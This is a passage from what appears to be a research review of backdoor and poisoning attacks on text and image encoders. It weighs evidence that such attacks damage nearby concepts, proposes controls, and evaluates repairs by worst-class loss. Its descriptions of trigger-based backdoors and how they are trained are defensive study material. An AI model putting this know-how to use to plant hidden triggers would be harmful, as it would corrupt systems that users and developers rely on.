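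The single-token attack had the same black-and-white target as the main experiment but did almost no damage. Related prompts and controls both clustered near $\Delta s=0$, with a few negative outliers. Much of this follows from the design, because the rest of the encoder is frozen. A prompt without the altered token keeps the same embedding, so the same seed should give the same picture. The outliers therefore probably come from other variation in the procedure. This makes the attack a good check on measurement noise, and it shows that a backdoor doesn't have to damage ordinary prompts. It doesn't test whether a gentler way of changing the whole encoder would also avoid damaging them.

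### Would honest retraining do the same?

Any retraining can shift an encoder's embeddings. To control for this, Chen and Zhu retrained the clean encoder on ordinary images and captions, without a backdoor, and found that $\Delta s$ stayed near zero. But they tested that encoder only on general prompts, so the comparison lacks the most important conditions.

| Training | Black-and-white prompts | General prompts |
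|---|---|---|
| Backdoor aimed at black-and-white | Clear loss | Near zero |
| Honest training on general captions | Not reported | Near zero |
| Honest training on black-and-white captions | Not reported | Not reported |

The last row is the most important. Suppose a photography studio wants its generator to treat "bnw" as an abbreviation for black-and-white photography. It could train the encoder to encode the new word like the old phrase and leave its encodings of other prompts unchanged. This is the same operation as the attack, apart from the developer's intention, so it would probably disturb the same neighbourhood.

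If it did, the backdoor would still be the reason the poisoned encoder's user could no longer get a black-and-white cat, but the damage wouldn't be specific to poisoning. Drift around black-and-white photography would be evidence that somebody had retrained the encoder near that concept, but an inspector would need other evidence to tell whether it was an attacker or a careless studio.

The Rickrolling paper contains a partial control for this. Struppek and colleagues ran their training with the backdoor switched off, so that they trained the altered encoder only to stay close to the original. They also varied the weight given to the backdoor relative to ordinary prompts. The results below are from attacks that replace the whole picture, whereas Chen and Zhu used attacks that add an attribute. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures how much a set of generated pictures differs from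 a set of real ones.

| Training | Mean similarity to the clean encoder | FID (lower is better) | Accuracy on photographs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 1.00 | 17.05 | 69.82% |
| Backdoor switched off | 0.99 | 17.68 | 69.11% |
| Standard attack | 0.98 | 17.54 | 69.24% |
| Backdoor weighted 50 times as heavily | 0.90 | 16.39 | 65.77% |
| Backdoor weighted 100 times as heavily | 0.40 | 140.91 | 8.75% |

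Mean SDS is one minus mean similarity, so it was about 0.02 for the standard attack and about 0.01 for the version without a backdoor. Because these figures are rounded, retraining alone could account for anywhere from a fifth of the drift to nearly all of it. The version without a backdoor did slightly worse than the attack on image quality and accuracy, so these scores give no sign of extra harm from the standard backdoor.

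This control is also easier than the one the black-and-white result needs. The encoder started as an exact copy of the original and was trained to keep matching it, so it had nothing new to learn. The control shows how much an encoder drifts during training, but gives little evidence about what happens when a developer attaches a new word to an old concept.

When Struppek and colleagues gave the backdoor 50 times its usual weight, similarity fell to 0.90 and accuracy dropped by four points, yet FID, a measure of image realism, improved. Someone who judged the encoder by FID alone would have preferred the more heavily poisoned version.

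### The target phrase and its neighbours

Of the 120 related prompts in the black-and-white test, 40 contain the attacker's target phrase, "black and white photo", with or without hyphens. Another 20 ask for a "black and white image". Only the remaining 60, which use "grayscale" or "monochrome", test whether the damage spreads to different words for the same thing. Chen and Zhu report their scores for all 120 together, so the loss could be mostly on prompts with the target phrase, mostly on the other prompts, or on both.

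Damage to the phrase itself still counts as collateral damage, because the user didn't type the trigger and didn't get what they asked for. But the claim that poisoning harms a semantic neighbourhood depends on the other prompts. Splitting the scores would also test Chen and Zhu's geometric explanation, in which the target stays almost still and nearby meanings shift around it.

The 120 prompts aren't independent either. Each subject appears six times, and two of its six descriptions differ only in their hyphens. If results for the same subject have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the mean is $1+5\times0.5=3.5$ times what the standard test assumes. Dividing 3.61 by $\sqrt{3.5}$ gives 1.93, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. But the same subjects appear among the controls, so a test that paired each subject with itself would remove some of the noise and could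 raise the result again. A better test would average the results of each subject's six prompts and analyse the 20 paired differences.

Chen and Zhu write that the shift was consistent across random seeds, but they don't say whether they repeated the poisoning or only the image generation. A thousand pictures from one poisoned encoder can show precisely what happened to that encoder, but a researcher has to poison several to learn what the attack usually does. Struppek and colleagues did this, training five encoders for each setting in the table above.

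### What the original papers found on ordinary prompts

Struppek and colleagues looked for damage and reported almost none. Pictures from prompts without a trigger differed only slightly between the clean and poisoned encoders, and they saw no loss of quality or content. For attacks that add an attribute, the clean scores stayed about the same even with 32 backdoors in one encoder. They drew those backdoors from 35 attributes, including "black and white photo".

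None of this contradicts the later study, because the test captions described everyday scenes and few would have included a request for a black-and-white picture. However, Chen and Zhu make the contrast look sharper than it is. They say the earlier paper found only a small drop in image-text similarity, from about 0.30 to 0.28. In that paper, the similarity score compares pictures made with the trigger to the attacker's chosen prompt, so it measures how well the attack worked and not how ordinary requests were affected.

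Shan and colleagues, who created Nightshade, measured how its effects spread to other concepts and found that they spread a lot. They poisoned single concepts in the image generator Stable Diffusion XL, then prompted it for 1,999 concepts at various distances from the poisoned one in the text embedding. They counted an image as a failure if a classifier identified it as something other than what the prompt requested. Clean generators failed less than 8% of the time.

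| Distance from the attacked concept | Average number of concepts | Failures with 100 poisoned images | With 200 | With 300 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

Failures become less common with distance from the attacked concept and more common with the number of poisoned images, but neither effect appears among the most distant concepts. This pattern is stronger evidence of a damaged neighbourhood than two groups of prompts can provide. It also illustrates dilution, because with 100 poisoned images the average failure rate over all the concepts is about 6%, even though most requests close to the attacked concept fail.

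Embedding distance didn't predict all of the damage. A generator poisoned on "fantasy art" also failed on prompts for paintings by Michael Whelan, a fantasy artist, even when the prompts didn't mention fantasy. Across four generators, poisoning an art style with 200 images spoiled 91% to 96% of the pictures whose prompts named an artist known for that style. A tester who chose neighbours only by their embeddings could miss these connections.

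Shan and colleagues also found that a simple mislabelling attack corrupts styles more easily than objects. They suggest this is because a style affects the whole picture, whereas an object occupies only part of it. The difference between black-and-white photography and dogs in the later study is consistent with this, although the two attacks work differently.

The Nightshade table can't serve as a replication, for several reasons. The researchers poisoned the training data of a whole generator and traced changes in the layers that connect words to regions of the picture, so the failures don't show that the text encoder had changed. They also measured damage to words related to the attacked word, such as "puppy" and "husky" after an attack on "dog", whereas Chen and Zhu looked at words related to the replacement, "cat". Finally, the attackers wanted the damage to spread because it stops users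 from avoiding the attack by rewording a prompt, and an intended effect wouldn't count as a side effect in a drug trial.

Damage can also build up across the whole generator. When Shan and colleagues poisoned 250 concepts with 100 images each, the average match score between pictures and prompts fell from 0.33 to 0.24 (random noise scores 0.20). At that point, even prompts that no attack targeted produced poor pictures, and an ordinary clean score would reveal the problem.

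### BadTextTower and the claim that clean text keeps its meaning

*Beyond Native Success* (Xiang, Yang and Jiang, June 2026) presented an attack called BadTextTower, which alters CLIP's text encoder so that a search for cars returns aeroplanes when the query contains a trigger. The paper states that "clean text inputs retain their semantics", which seems to conflict with the black-and-white result.

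The main support for the claim is a classification test. The poisoned encoder matched photographs to ten labels, such as "a photo of an airplane", with 97.97% accuracy. Changing the trigger or the word for the source object left accuracy between 97.97% and 98.05%. The attack clearly didn't ruin the encoder, but the training used the same ten labels. It rewarded the encoder for classifying pictures correctly with them and for keeping the labels' embeddings near the originals. The test therefore included no new text, though its photographs may have been new.

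Ten broad labels are also easy to tell apart. The embedding of "a photo of an airplane" could move a long way and still be closer to pictures of airplanes than to those of frogs or ships. A shift that made "seaplane" or "jet fighter" return the wrong pictures might not lower the score.

Xiang and colleagues also report a mean prompt drift of 0.0627 but don't define the measure, so the number can't yet support the claim. If it is one minus cosine similarity, it is about three times the average drift in the standard Rickrolling attack, which was measured on different prompts. If it is the Euclidean distance between embeddings of length 1, it corresponds to an SDS of about 0.002, because SDS is half the squared distance for such embeddings.

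The paper's larger search tests used natural captions, but they compared queries with and without the trigger to find out whether the attack worked. Detecting collateral damage requires comparing results for the same trigger-free query before and after the poisoning, and no test in the paper does this for text close to the target.

The two studies are compatible because Xiang and colleagues tested labels that the training protected, while Chen and Zhu tested a neighbourhood of text that the training mostly left alone. A direct comparison could reuse the 375 matches for "airplane", "plane", "aircraft" or "jet" that Xiang and colleagues found in a public collection of captions when building the search test. Running those captions through the clean and poisoned encoders, without the trigger, would show whether aeroplane queries had drifted and whether they still found the right pictures.

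### Controls that would settle the matter

The most useful experiment would train two groups of encoders from the same starting point. One group would receive the backdoor. The other would learn an honest new word for black-and-white photography, with the same amount of training and the same reward for leaving other prompts alone. Both groups would then face the same related and control prompts. If $D$ is the average drift or loss in a group, the part specific to poisoning is

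$$\left(D^{\text{poisoned}}_{\text{related}}-D^{\text{poisoned}}_{\text{control}}\right)-\left(D^{\text{honest}}_{\text{related}}-D^{\text{honest}}_{\text{control}}\right).$$

Suppose the poisoned encoders have a mean SDS of 0.09 on related prompts and 0.01 on controls, and the honest ones have 0.06 and 0.01. Subtracting each group's control score and comparing the groups gives $0.08-0.05=0.03$, so most of the extra drift would come from retraining near the concept. A result near zero would mean that the present evidence is of a hazard of retraining in general. A third group, retrained on unrelated captions and tested on the same prompts, would show whether only training near the concept causes damage.

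The experiments also need a wider range of prompts. Researchers could arrange them by distance from the target, as Shan and colleagues did, and report the target phrase separately. The controls should include other styles, such as sepia, watercolour and neon, which the neutral prompts don't test.

For black-and-white photography, function can also be measured much more simply than with CLIP's score. A grayscale picture has almost no colour in its pixels, so a short program can count how many requests for black and white produced colour images. Chen and Zhu show striking examples of this failure but don't report how often it happened. Developers would learn more from a rise in the failure rate from, say, 2% to 30% than from a shift in similarity, and the count wouldn't depend on another AI model's judgement.

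Computing time is unlikely to be the obstacle. Struppek and colleagues inserted a single backdoor in less than two minutes, so a laboratory could produce dozens of poisoned and clean encoders in a day. Generating the pictures would take longer. With 20 encoders in each of three groups, 240 prompts and one picture per prompt, the experiment would need 14,400 pictures. Shan and colleagues generated more than that, 20,000, to calculate one model's overall scores.

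## How poisoning may distort the meanings around its target

Chen and Zhu attribute the damage to nearby prompts to a conflict between two training goals. Their explanation is plausible and fits most of their measurements, but they tested it only indirectly, and benign changes to a model can leave similar patterns.

### Two goals that conflict

Struppek and colleagues trained their encoder with an attack goal, which moves triggered prompts towards the attacker's target, and a preservation goal, which keeps a sample of ordinary captions in place. The goals conflict because the same weights process every prompt, so a change that moves triggered prompts tends to move others too.

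According to Chen and Zhu, this conflict distorts the meanings close to the target. The target itself hardly moves, because the preservation goal holds it in place. But poisoning moves triggered prompts from all over the embedding space into the area around the target, which displaces the ordinary prompts already there.

The claim that the target stays still is doubtful. The preservation goal protects a meaning only if the sampled captions mention it or something similar, and most meanings rarely appear in captions. Shan and colleagues counted words in the captions of a large public collection and found "fantasy" in 0.04% of them and "neon" in 0.024%. If black-and-white photography is as common as fantasy and each training step samples 100 captions, only about 1 step in 25 would include a caption that mentions it, while every step pulls triggered prompts towards it. The attack might therefore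 distort meanings near the target simply because the preservation goal so rarely counteracts this pull.

Both accounts predict local damage, but they differ on how far the attacker's target phrase, "black and white photo", should drift. If the target stays still while nearby phrases move away from it, it should drift less than "grayscale photo". If the phrases in that area merely lack protection, the target should drift at least as much as "grayscale photo".

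### Drift as a vector

The semantic drift score (SDS) measures how far an embedding has turned but not which way. The drift vector keeps that information:

$$\Delta f(x)=f_{\text{poisoned}}(x)-f_{\text{clean}}(x).$$

If a prompt's embedding moves from $(3,4)$ to $(4,3)$, its SDS is 0.04 and its drift vector is $(1,-1)$. If it moves to $(1.76,4.68)$ instead, the SDS is still 0.04, but the drift vector is $(-1.24,0.68)$, which points almost the opposite way.

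If every black-and-white prompt drifted by the same vector, the neighbourhood would move but keep its shape. To describe a change of shape, Chen and Zhu look at how drift varies from one prompt to the next. For a target $x_0$ and a neighbour a small step $\delta$ away, they use the approximation

$$\Delta f(x_0+\delta)\approx\Delta f(x_0)+J(x_0)\,\delta.$$

The first term is the drift of the target itself, and the second is the extra drift that the neighbour gets from being a step away. $J$ is a Jacobian, a table of how each output changes with each input. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ gives the change in output $i$ for each unit of change in input $j$. Here the outputs are the numbers in the drift vector. With two inputs and two outputs, the table might be

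$$J=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0&0.1\end{pmatrix}.$$

A step of 0.10 then changes the drift by 0.05 along the first input and by 0.01 along the second. The approximation is called first-order because it treats these effects as straight lines, which works only for small steps. According to Chen and Zhu, the approximation's first term is small around an attacker's target and its second term is large.

### How much drift varies between neighbours

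Chen and Zhu did not calculate a Jacobian. They took a prompt $x_0$, made $M$ neighbours by swapping words, and compared $x_0$ with each neighbour in two ways. Let $c_i$ be the distance between the clean embeddings of $x_0$ and neighbour $i$, and let $d_i$ be the distance between their drift vectors. The local sensitivity is the average ratio of the two:

$$g=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{d_i}{c_i}.$$

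The published formula also adds a tiny constant to $c_i$ to avoid dividing by zero. If two prompts are 0.10 apart in the clean encoder and their drift vectors differ by 0.05, the ratio is 0.5. In the poisoned encoder, those prompts could be from 0.05 to 0.15 apart, depending on whether the drift brought them together or separated them. The measure therefore shows how much a neighbourhood was distorted, but not whether it shrank or stretched.

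Style prompts near the target tended to have higher local sensitivity than controls. Chen and Zhu show this as a gap between two curves and report no average or significance test, and some of the gap may come from how they chose neighbours. For style prompts, they kept the subject and changed the description, so the neighbour of "black and white photo" could be the same phrase with hyphens. A control might go from "photo" to "close-up photo", which is probably a bigger change. If the hyphenated pair is 0.02 apart, the control pair is 0.10 apart, and the drift vectors differ by 0.01 in both, then local sensitivity is 0.5 for the hyphenated pair and 0.1 for the control pair, only because the hyphenated pair is closer together.

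By default, the procedure also adds a random phrase such as "cinematic lighting" to about 70% of neighbours. This probably makes the step sizes more alike, but some of the measured variation then has nothing to do with black and white. Reporting the top and bottom of the fraction separately would show how much these choices matter.

Word swaps are also larger than the tiny steps the approximation assumes, since no prompt lies halfway between "grayscale" and "monochrome". A researcher could calculate a true Jacobian from the numbers that represent each token inside the encoder, but most small changes to those numbers don't correspond to any word. Differences between real prompts are arguably more relevant to users, though they are weaker evidence for the formula.

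### Drift along a few directions

The other measure tests whether neighbours drift in many different ways or mostly along a few shared directions. Chen and Zhu put the differences $\Delta f(x_i)-\Delta f(x_0)$ into a matrix, one row per neighbour, and calculated its singular values $s_1, s_2, \dots$, which give the strength of the variation along a series of perpendicular directions, strongest first. The explained variance of the first $k$ directions is

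$$\mathrm{EVR@}k=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k}s_j^2}{\sum_j s_j^2}.$$

Drift is "low-rank" when a few directions account for nearly all of it. For example, if the singular values are 3, 1 and 0.5, their squares are 9, 1 and 0.25, which add up to 10.25. The first direction accounts for $9/10.25$, or 88%, of the drift, and the first two together account for 98%.

The first two directions explained more of the variation for style prompts than for controls. This comparison is essential because small neighbourhoods give high values anyway. Each style had six descriptions, so a prompt had only five alternatives. Without the added phrases, five differences can vary along at most five directions, so the strongest two must explain at least 40% of the variation, even if poisoning scattered the prompts at random.

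A text encoder processes a prompt in a series of layers. At each layer, Chen and Zhu then subtracted the clean encoder's internal values from the poisoned encoder's. In the black-and-white attack, a few directions dominated the changes at layer after layer. In the dog attack, the changes spread over more directions and were less consistent between layers.

The agreement between layers is weaker evidence than it looks, because each layer works on the previous layer's output and an early shift can persist to the end. The changes in dog prompts could also look more scattered merely because the attack had a weaker effect on them, since they drifted little more than their controls. Suppose ordinary retraining contributes singular values of 1 and 0.5 in both attacks. A backdoor direction with a value of 3 would then explain 88% of the variation, while one with a value of 1 would explain only 44%.

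### Birds compressed towards a lorikeet

Noisy Alignment, the attack on an image encoder, compresses embeddings by design. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* splits the embedding of a triggered image into a part of length $\alpha$ that points towards the target and a remainder $v_\perp$, of length $\|v_\perp\|$, at right angles to it. The similarity to the target is

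$$\cos=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\alpha^2+\|v_\perp\|^2}}.$$

If $\alpha=0.6$ and the remainder has length 0.8, the similarity is 0.6. Cutting the remainder to 0.2 raises the similarity to 0.95 without increasing $\alpha$. But the remainder represents whatever else the encoder detected in the picture, so the embeddings of triggered images lose much of that content.

Chen and Zhu found a similar pattern in pictures of birds without the trigger. In a two-dimensional plot, the clean encoder spread the birds widely, while the poisoned encoder put them close to a line pointing towards the lorikeet, the attacker's target. Training's pull towards the lorikeet could explain why other birds drifted slightly more than lorikeets, which were already there.

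However, a two-dimensional plot can't show differences in the other dimensions, and the attack's original paper reports that the model stayed accurate on clean images. The birds' embeddings may be closer together but still far enough apart for a classifier to distinguish. One could test whether the compression does any harm by counting how many trigger-free pictures of other birds the classifier labels as lorikeets before and after poisoning.

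### Why styles might be more fragile than objects

A black-and-white style can apply to a cat, a lake or a robot. Chen and Zhu suggest that an encoder therefore represents a style as a direction shared by many prompts, so an attack that disturbs the direction affects all of them. An object such as a dog may occupy a compact region, which would keep the damage local. But they tested only two styles and one object, and these targets may also differ in how common they are in the training data or in how far the attack had to move triggered prompts.

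Another possibility is that CLIP represents styles weakly even before poisoning. *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?* (2025) found that it favours objects, scenes and composition over features such as brushwork and colour palette. CLIP mislabelled one post-impressionist painting as "academic", scoring that style 0.171 and the true one 0.167. When scores are this close, a slight shift could change the label. The study used clean encoders, so it doesn't show whether this is why poisoned ones fail on styles.

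Concepts of objects can also be easily damaged. Developers use concept erasure to stop an image generator from producing something, such as nudity or an artist's style. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025), erasing "cup" reduced accuracy for "wine glass" from over 90% to under 50% with every method tested. Erasure changes how the generator responds to the word "cup", whereas the dog backdoor only linked a new trigger to an existing concept. The dog attack may have done little harm because it required a smaller change, rather than because dogs are objects.

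### Similar patterns without an attacker

Many erasure methods also combine two goals, changing one concept and preserving others. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) measured how far the side effects of erasure spread. They erased one concept at a time, generated 500 pictures for each of 25 concepts, and used a classifier to check whether each picture showed the concept in its prompt. Erasing "English springer" made the generator worse at drawing other dog breeds but had little effect on most vehicles, buildings and instruments.

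The exceptions were oboes and bell cotes (small structures that hold church bells). The original generator drew these recognisably only about 60% of the time, and they got worse whichever concept the researchers erased. In a later version of Stable Diffusion, the sensitive concepts were bell cotes and projectors. A tester should therefore include concepts that the clean model already handles badly, even if they are unrelated to the suspected target.

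Bui and colleagues also found less damage when they replaced a concept with a close relative, such as another breed of spaniel, than with something unrelated. If backdoors behave the same way, attacks that move triggered inputs farther should cause more collateral damage. These experiments support the idea that conflicting goals cause local harm, but they changed the part of the generator that makes the picture, so they aren't evidence that a text encoder's embeddings warp. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) points to overlap between the representations of related concepts, and notes that confining an edit to one region of the picture doesn't fully protect those concepts.

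Training on narrow material without a backdoor can also cause drift in a consistent direction. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 language models trained on material such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. The researchers ran 10,000 unrelated texts through each model before and after training and averaged the change in its internal values over the first five tokens. The average often revealed the subject of the training. For one baking model, it translated into words such as "culinary".

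These traces appeared on unrelated text, whereas Chen and Zhu's controls barely moved. The preservation goal may explain the difference, since mixing unrelated text into the language models' training removed most of the trace. If some trace survives in a poisoned encoder, a tester with a reference encoder could average the drift over many prompts and see which concepts lie in that direction. This might reveal an unknown target, but it would not show why the encoder was trained that way.

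### What a mechanism adds to the evidence

Drug-safety reviewers often have to decide how much weight to give a plausible mechanism. The FDA (2024) tells its staff to treat biological plausibility as an important part of judging whether a drug caused a harm, alongside all other data. Hammad, Afsar and colleagues (2023), in *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals*, warn against relying too heavily on either its presence or its absence. A drug may cause harm through an undiscovered mechanism, and a mechanism seen in animals may not matter in people.

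*GLP‐1 receptor agonists and serious adverse events* (Ueda, 2026) suggests treating a mechanism as part of the prior probability, which is how likely the harm seemed before the clinical results arrived. If a result is four times as likely when a drug causes the harm as when it doesn't, a reviewer who began at 50% should move to 80%, while one who began at 10% should move only to 31%. The geometric account can make the black-and-white result more credible in the same way, but by less than a mechanism established beforehand would. Chen and Zhu built their model after seeing the drift and tested it on the same kind of attack, so the model and the result aren't independent.

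GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity, show how a clear mechanism can mislead. In rodents, they activate receptors on certain thyroid cells and cause tumours. Human thyroid cells have far fewer of these receptors, and Ueda concludes that the human evidence doesn't consistently support a link with thyroid cancer. Large, well-designed cohort studies have generally found no increase, although one analysis of trials found odds 1.55 times as high. The dog attack is similar because the embeddings drifted but the pictures didn't clearly get worse.

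Researchers can still use a mechanism to decide what to test next. According to *Benfluorex and Unexplained Valvular Heart Disease*, evidence about the 5-HT2B receptor led to warnings about other drugs that strongly activate it. *Incidence of heart valve disease in women*, however, found no increased risk with bromocriptine, which partially activates the receptor. If an attack targets black-and-white photography, the geometric account suggests testing prompts for sepia or film noir, which may share some of the same directions.

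Researchers can also test the mechanism much more directly in an encoder than in a patient. When the narrow-training researchers removed the average change from their language models, the models did worse on the training material and better on unrelated text, which is evidence that the change was affecting behaviour. A similar experiment could remove the two strongest drift directions from a poisoned encoder's embeddings and generate the black-and-white pictures again from the same seeds. If this restored the missing style and removing two random directions didn't, drift along the two strongest directions would be a cause of the damage.

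## Controlled experiments on repaired models

A developer who finds a backdoor in a model can discard the model or try to repair it. A repair changes weights that also process ordinary inputs, so it can cause collateral damage of its own. In image classifiers, Song and colleagues found repairs that scored well on ASR and average accuracy but badly damaged individual classes. For text encoders, there is so far only a prediction by Chen and Zhu that removing a trigger would leave the damage around the attacker's target in place. They did not repair an encoder to test this.

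### How repair works

Retraining from scratch is often impractical because a developer who downloaded a model may lack the original training data or enough computing power. Most repairs therefore start from the poisoned model and a small set of trusted examples. The simplest is fine-tuning, or training the model further on those examples. Wei, Liu and Zha (2024) found in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* that fine-tuning often produces weights that work well on ordinary images but still respond to the trigger. Against one attack, fine-tuning left ASR at 96%.

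Their own method, D3, moves some of the weights as far as it can from their poisoned values while limiting the error on trusted examples:

$$\max_\theta\; d(\theta,\theta_0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_{\text{clean}}(\theta)\le\varepsilon.$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\theta_0$ for their poisoned values, $d$ for the distance between them, $L_{\text{clean}}$ for the average error and $\varepsilon$ for the limit. Against the same attack, D3 cut ASR to 0.22%. But the limit applies to average error, so D3 can meet it while some classes get worse, as long as others get better.

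Many papers on defences don't report even average accuracy on clean inputs. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 defence papers. About 65% of the papers at AI conferences reported ASR and 48% reported clean accuracy. At security conferences, 80% reported ASR and 39% reported clean accuracy. When Abad and colleagues tested a selection of defences on ImageNet-1K, an image dataset with 1,000 classes, only one removed the backdoor and left a usable classifier. The others left ASR high or reduced accuracy to nearly zero. A paper that reported only ASR could therefore count a defence as successful even if it had made the classifier unusable.

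### Worst-class and tail loss

Song and colleagues compare accuracy on each class before and after the repair. If $A_c$ is accuracy on class $c$, the loss is

$$D_c=\max\left(0,\;A_c^{\text{before}}-A_c^{\text{after}}\right).$$

A class that improves scores zero, so its gain can't offset another class's loss. Worst-class loss is the largest $D_c$. Since it can be the same whether one class is ruined or ten, the study also reports tail loss, the average loss over the worst-hit 20% of classes. In one CIFAR-10 repair, the two worst-hit of the ten classes lost 15.53 and 2.03 points, so the tail loss was 8.78.

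The main experiments used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and GTSRB, which has 43 kinds of traffic sign. The three attacks differ in their triggers. BadNet uses a fixed patch, WaNet slightly warps the image, and Input-Aware uses a pattern that varies from image to image.

The six repairs included fine-tuning and D3. Two others, Fine-Pruning and ANP, switch off suspect neurons. NAD trains the model to imitate a fine-tuned copy of itself, and I-BAU searches for trigger-like disturbances and trains the model to ignore them.

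Song and colleagues ran each repair three times, each time with a different 5% of the training images as trusted examples. From each run, they kept the version with the highest overall accuracy among those with an ASR of 10% or less. They looked at individual classes only after choosing a version, so a developer relying on the usual scores could have shipped a model with the losses they found.

### A better average and a much worse class

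The clearest case is D3's repair of classifiers poisoned with Input-Aware.

| | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---:|---:|
| ASR before repair | 86.25% | 95.06% |
| ASR after repair | 0.05% | 0.00% |
| Change in overall accuracy | +0.72 points | +1.87 points |
| Worst-class loss | 25.00 points | 2.63 points |
| Tail loss | 11.13 points | 2.20 points |

On CIFAR-100, the worst-hit class lost between 24 and 26 points in every run. The 20 worst-hit classes together lost about 223 points. The average over all 100 classes still rose by 0.72 points, so the other 80 must have gained about 295 points in total, an average of 3.7 each.

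A common summary score doesn't register this. Wei and colleagues rate repairs by

$$\mathrm{DER}=\frac{\max(0,\Delta\mathrm{ASR})-\max(0,\Delta\mathrm{ACC})+1}{2},$$

where $\Delta\mathrm{ASR}$ and $\Delta\mathrm{ACC}$ are the falls in ASR and overall accuracy. The CIFAR-100 repair scores 0.93, exactly what it would have scored if no class had lost anything.

Some of the loss could be chance, because the worst of 100 classes will look bad even if the changes are random. CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class, so each image is worth one point. Suppose 20 images in every class switched at random between right and wrong. The net change in a class would have a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{20}\approx4.5$ points, and the worst of 100 classes would typically lose about 11. A loss of 25 points is too large to explain this way, but chance could explain some of the study's smaller losses, such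 as the worst-class loss of 9 points on CIFAR-100 after fine-tuning a WaNet classifier.

Losses may have been much smaller on CIFAR-10 because it had more trusted examples per class. Each repair had 2,500 trusted examples, or about 250 per class on CIFAR-10 but only 25 on CIFAR-100. Fine-tuning a WaNet classifier on CIFAR-10 did even less harm, with a worst-class loss of 0.75 points, but it left ASR at 9.83%, barely under the 10% limit. Against Input-Aware, fine-tuning did not get ASR below 10% on any of the three collections.

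The main result held when the attack targeted other classes. Across three target classes on CIFAR-100, D3's tail loss after Input-Aware stayed between 11.13 and 12.90 points. The classifier's design mattered more, with ANP's tail loss after WaNet ranging from 2.63 points on one design to 15.42 on another. Each combination started from a single poisoned classifier, so the three runs measure variation in the repair but not in the attack.

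### Different repairs harm different classes

In 36 of the 48 combinations of collection, attack and repair, the attacker's target was not the worst-hit class in any run, so checking only that class would have missed the largest loss. In the CIFAR-100 example above, the target lost just 1 point.

There were exceptions. When ANP repaired a BadNet classifier on CIFAR-100, accuracy fell by 52 points on the target class but only 1.91 points overall, and the repair would still have a DER of 0.91. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks using Activation-Guided Model Editing* (2024) had already acknowledged a similar problem with its own method, which could make a classifier unlearn the whole target class rather than just the triggered images.

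Song and colleagues also checked whether different repairs harmed the same classes. For each pair of repairs, they listed the worst-hit 20% of classes under each and divided the number of classes on both lists by the number on at least one. The median score was 0.22. On CIFAR-100, two lists of 20 classes with seven in common would score about 0.21, while two random lists would share about four and score 0.11. Some pairs scored as high as 0.75, but no CIFAR-100 pair exceeded 0.40. A tester therefore can't reuse one list of fragile classes for every repair.

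### Encoders have no list of classes

All of these results come from image classifiers, whose labels divide the test images into ready-made groups. A text encoder accepts any prompt, so evaluators have to decide whether "grayscale photo" and "film noir" belong together before calculating a worst-group loss. Anyone who tries enough groupings after seeing the results will find one that appears to show severe damage.

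Damage can also be measured by distance from the edited concept instead of by class. *RippleBench* (2025) defines a ripple effect as the average change in a model's performance on concepts at a given distance from the edited one. Plotting this change against distance gives a curve and requires no fixed list of meanings. But each point on the curve is still an average. If sepia and watercolour are the only concepts at a given distance from black-and-white photography, and a repair ruins only sepia, the curve shows half of sepia's loss. Also reporting the tail loss at each distance would make such damage harder to miss.

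### Does removing the trigger repair the damage around the target?

In *T2IShield*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) repaired image generators by treating the trigger as a concept and erasing it, so that the generator represents the trigger as it would an empty prompt. They tried two editing tools on the Rickrolling attack. ReFACT edits the text encoder, while UCE edits the layers through which the image-generating model uses the embedding.

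Both tools cut ASR from over 90% to zero for all eight Rickrolling triggers. Wang and colleagues also measured how closely the repaired generator's pictures resembled those from prompts without the trigger. The average similarity rose from 0.51 to 0.90 with ReFACT, but only to 0.53 with UCE, which stopped the attacker's picture from appearing but did not give users the picture they wanted.

These tests used prompts that contained a trigger. Chen and Zhu argue that ordinary prompts near the attacker's target would still fail. If the edit mainly changes how the encoder represents the trigger, then for any prompt $x$ without it,

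$$f_{\text{repaired}}(x)\approx f_{\text{poisoned}}(x),$$

and whatever drift the attack caused is still there.

How well this argument holds depends on the tool. UCE doesn't change the text encoder, so the two embeddings are identical and SDS can't improve. But UCE changes how the generator uses those embeddings, so the pictures could get better or worse. ReFACT changes weights that trigger-free prompts also pass through, so the approximation needs testing there. It would be surprising if the edit restored black-and-white photography, since its goal doesn't refer to that style.

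A more serious possibility is that the repair causes new damage. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* reports that when UCE erased ordinary concepts, accuracy on the concepts it was meant to preserve fell from about 92% to 67%. With five other methods, accuracy fell to between 53% and 60%, and the losses were greatest for concepts close to the erased one. Bui and colleagues erased "English springer" by replacing it with an empty prompt, as T2IShield does with triggers, and this made the model worse at generating other dog breeds.

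Erasing a trigger may do less harm if nobody uses it for anything else. The Rickrolling triggers in the T2IShield tests were unusual characters, such as lookalikes of ordinary letters. But in Chen and Zhu's main example, the trigger is "6", and erasing it could spoil pictures requested with "6 cats" and perhaps those requested with "7 cats". T2IShield's similarity score could miss this damage because its comparison pictures come from prompts without the trigger. A tester should check prompts close to the trigger as well as those close to the target.

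### Why the comparison takes three models

Suppose a tester counts how many trigger-free requests for black-and-white pictures succeed. These invented results show four possible histories:

| What happened | Clean | Poisoned | Repaired |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The attack did damage and the repair left it | 95% | 70% | 70% |
| The attack did no damage but the repair did | 95% | 95% | 70% |
| Both did damage | 95% | 80% | 70% |
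| The attack did damage and the repair undid most of it | 95% | 70% | 93% |

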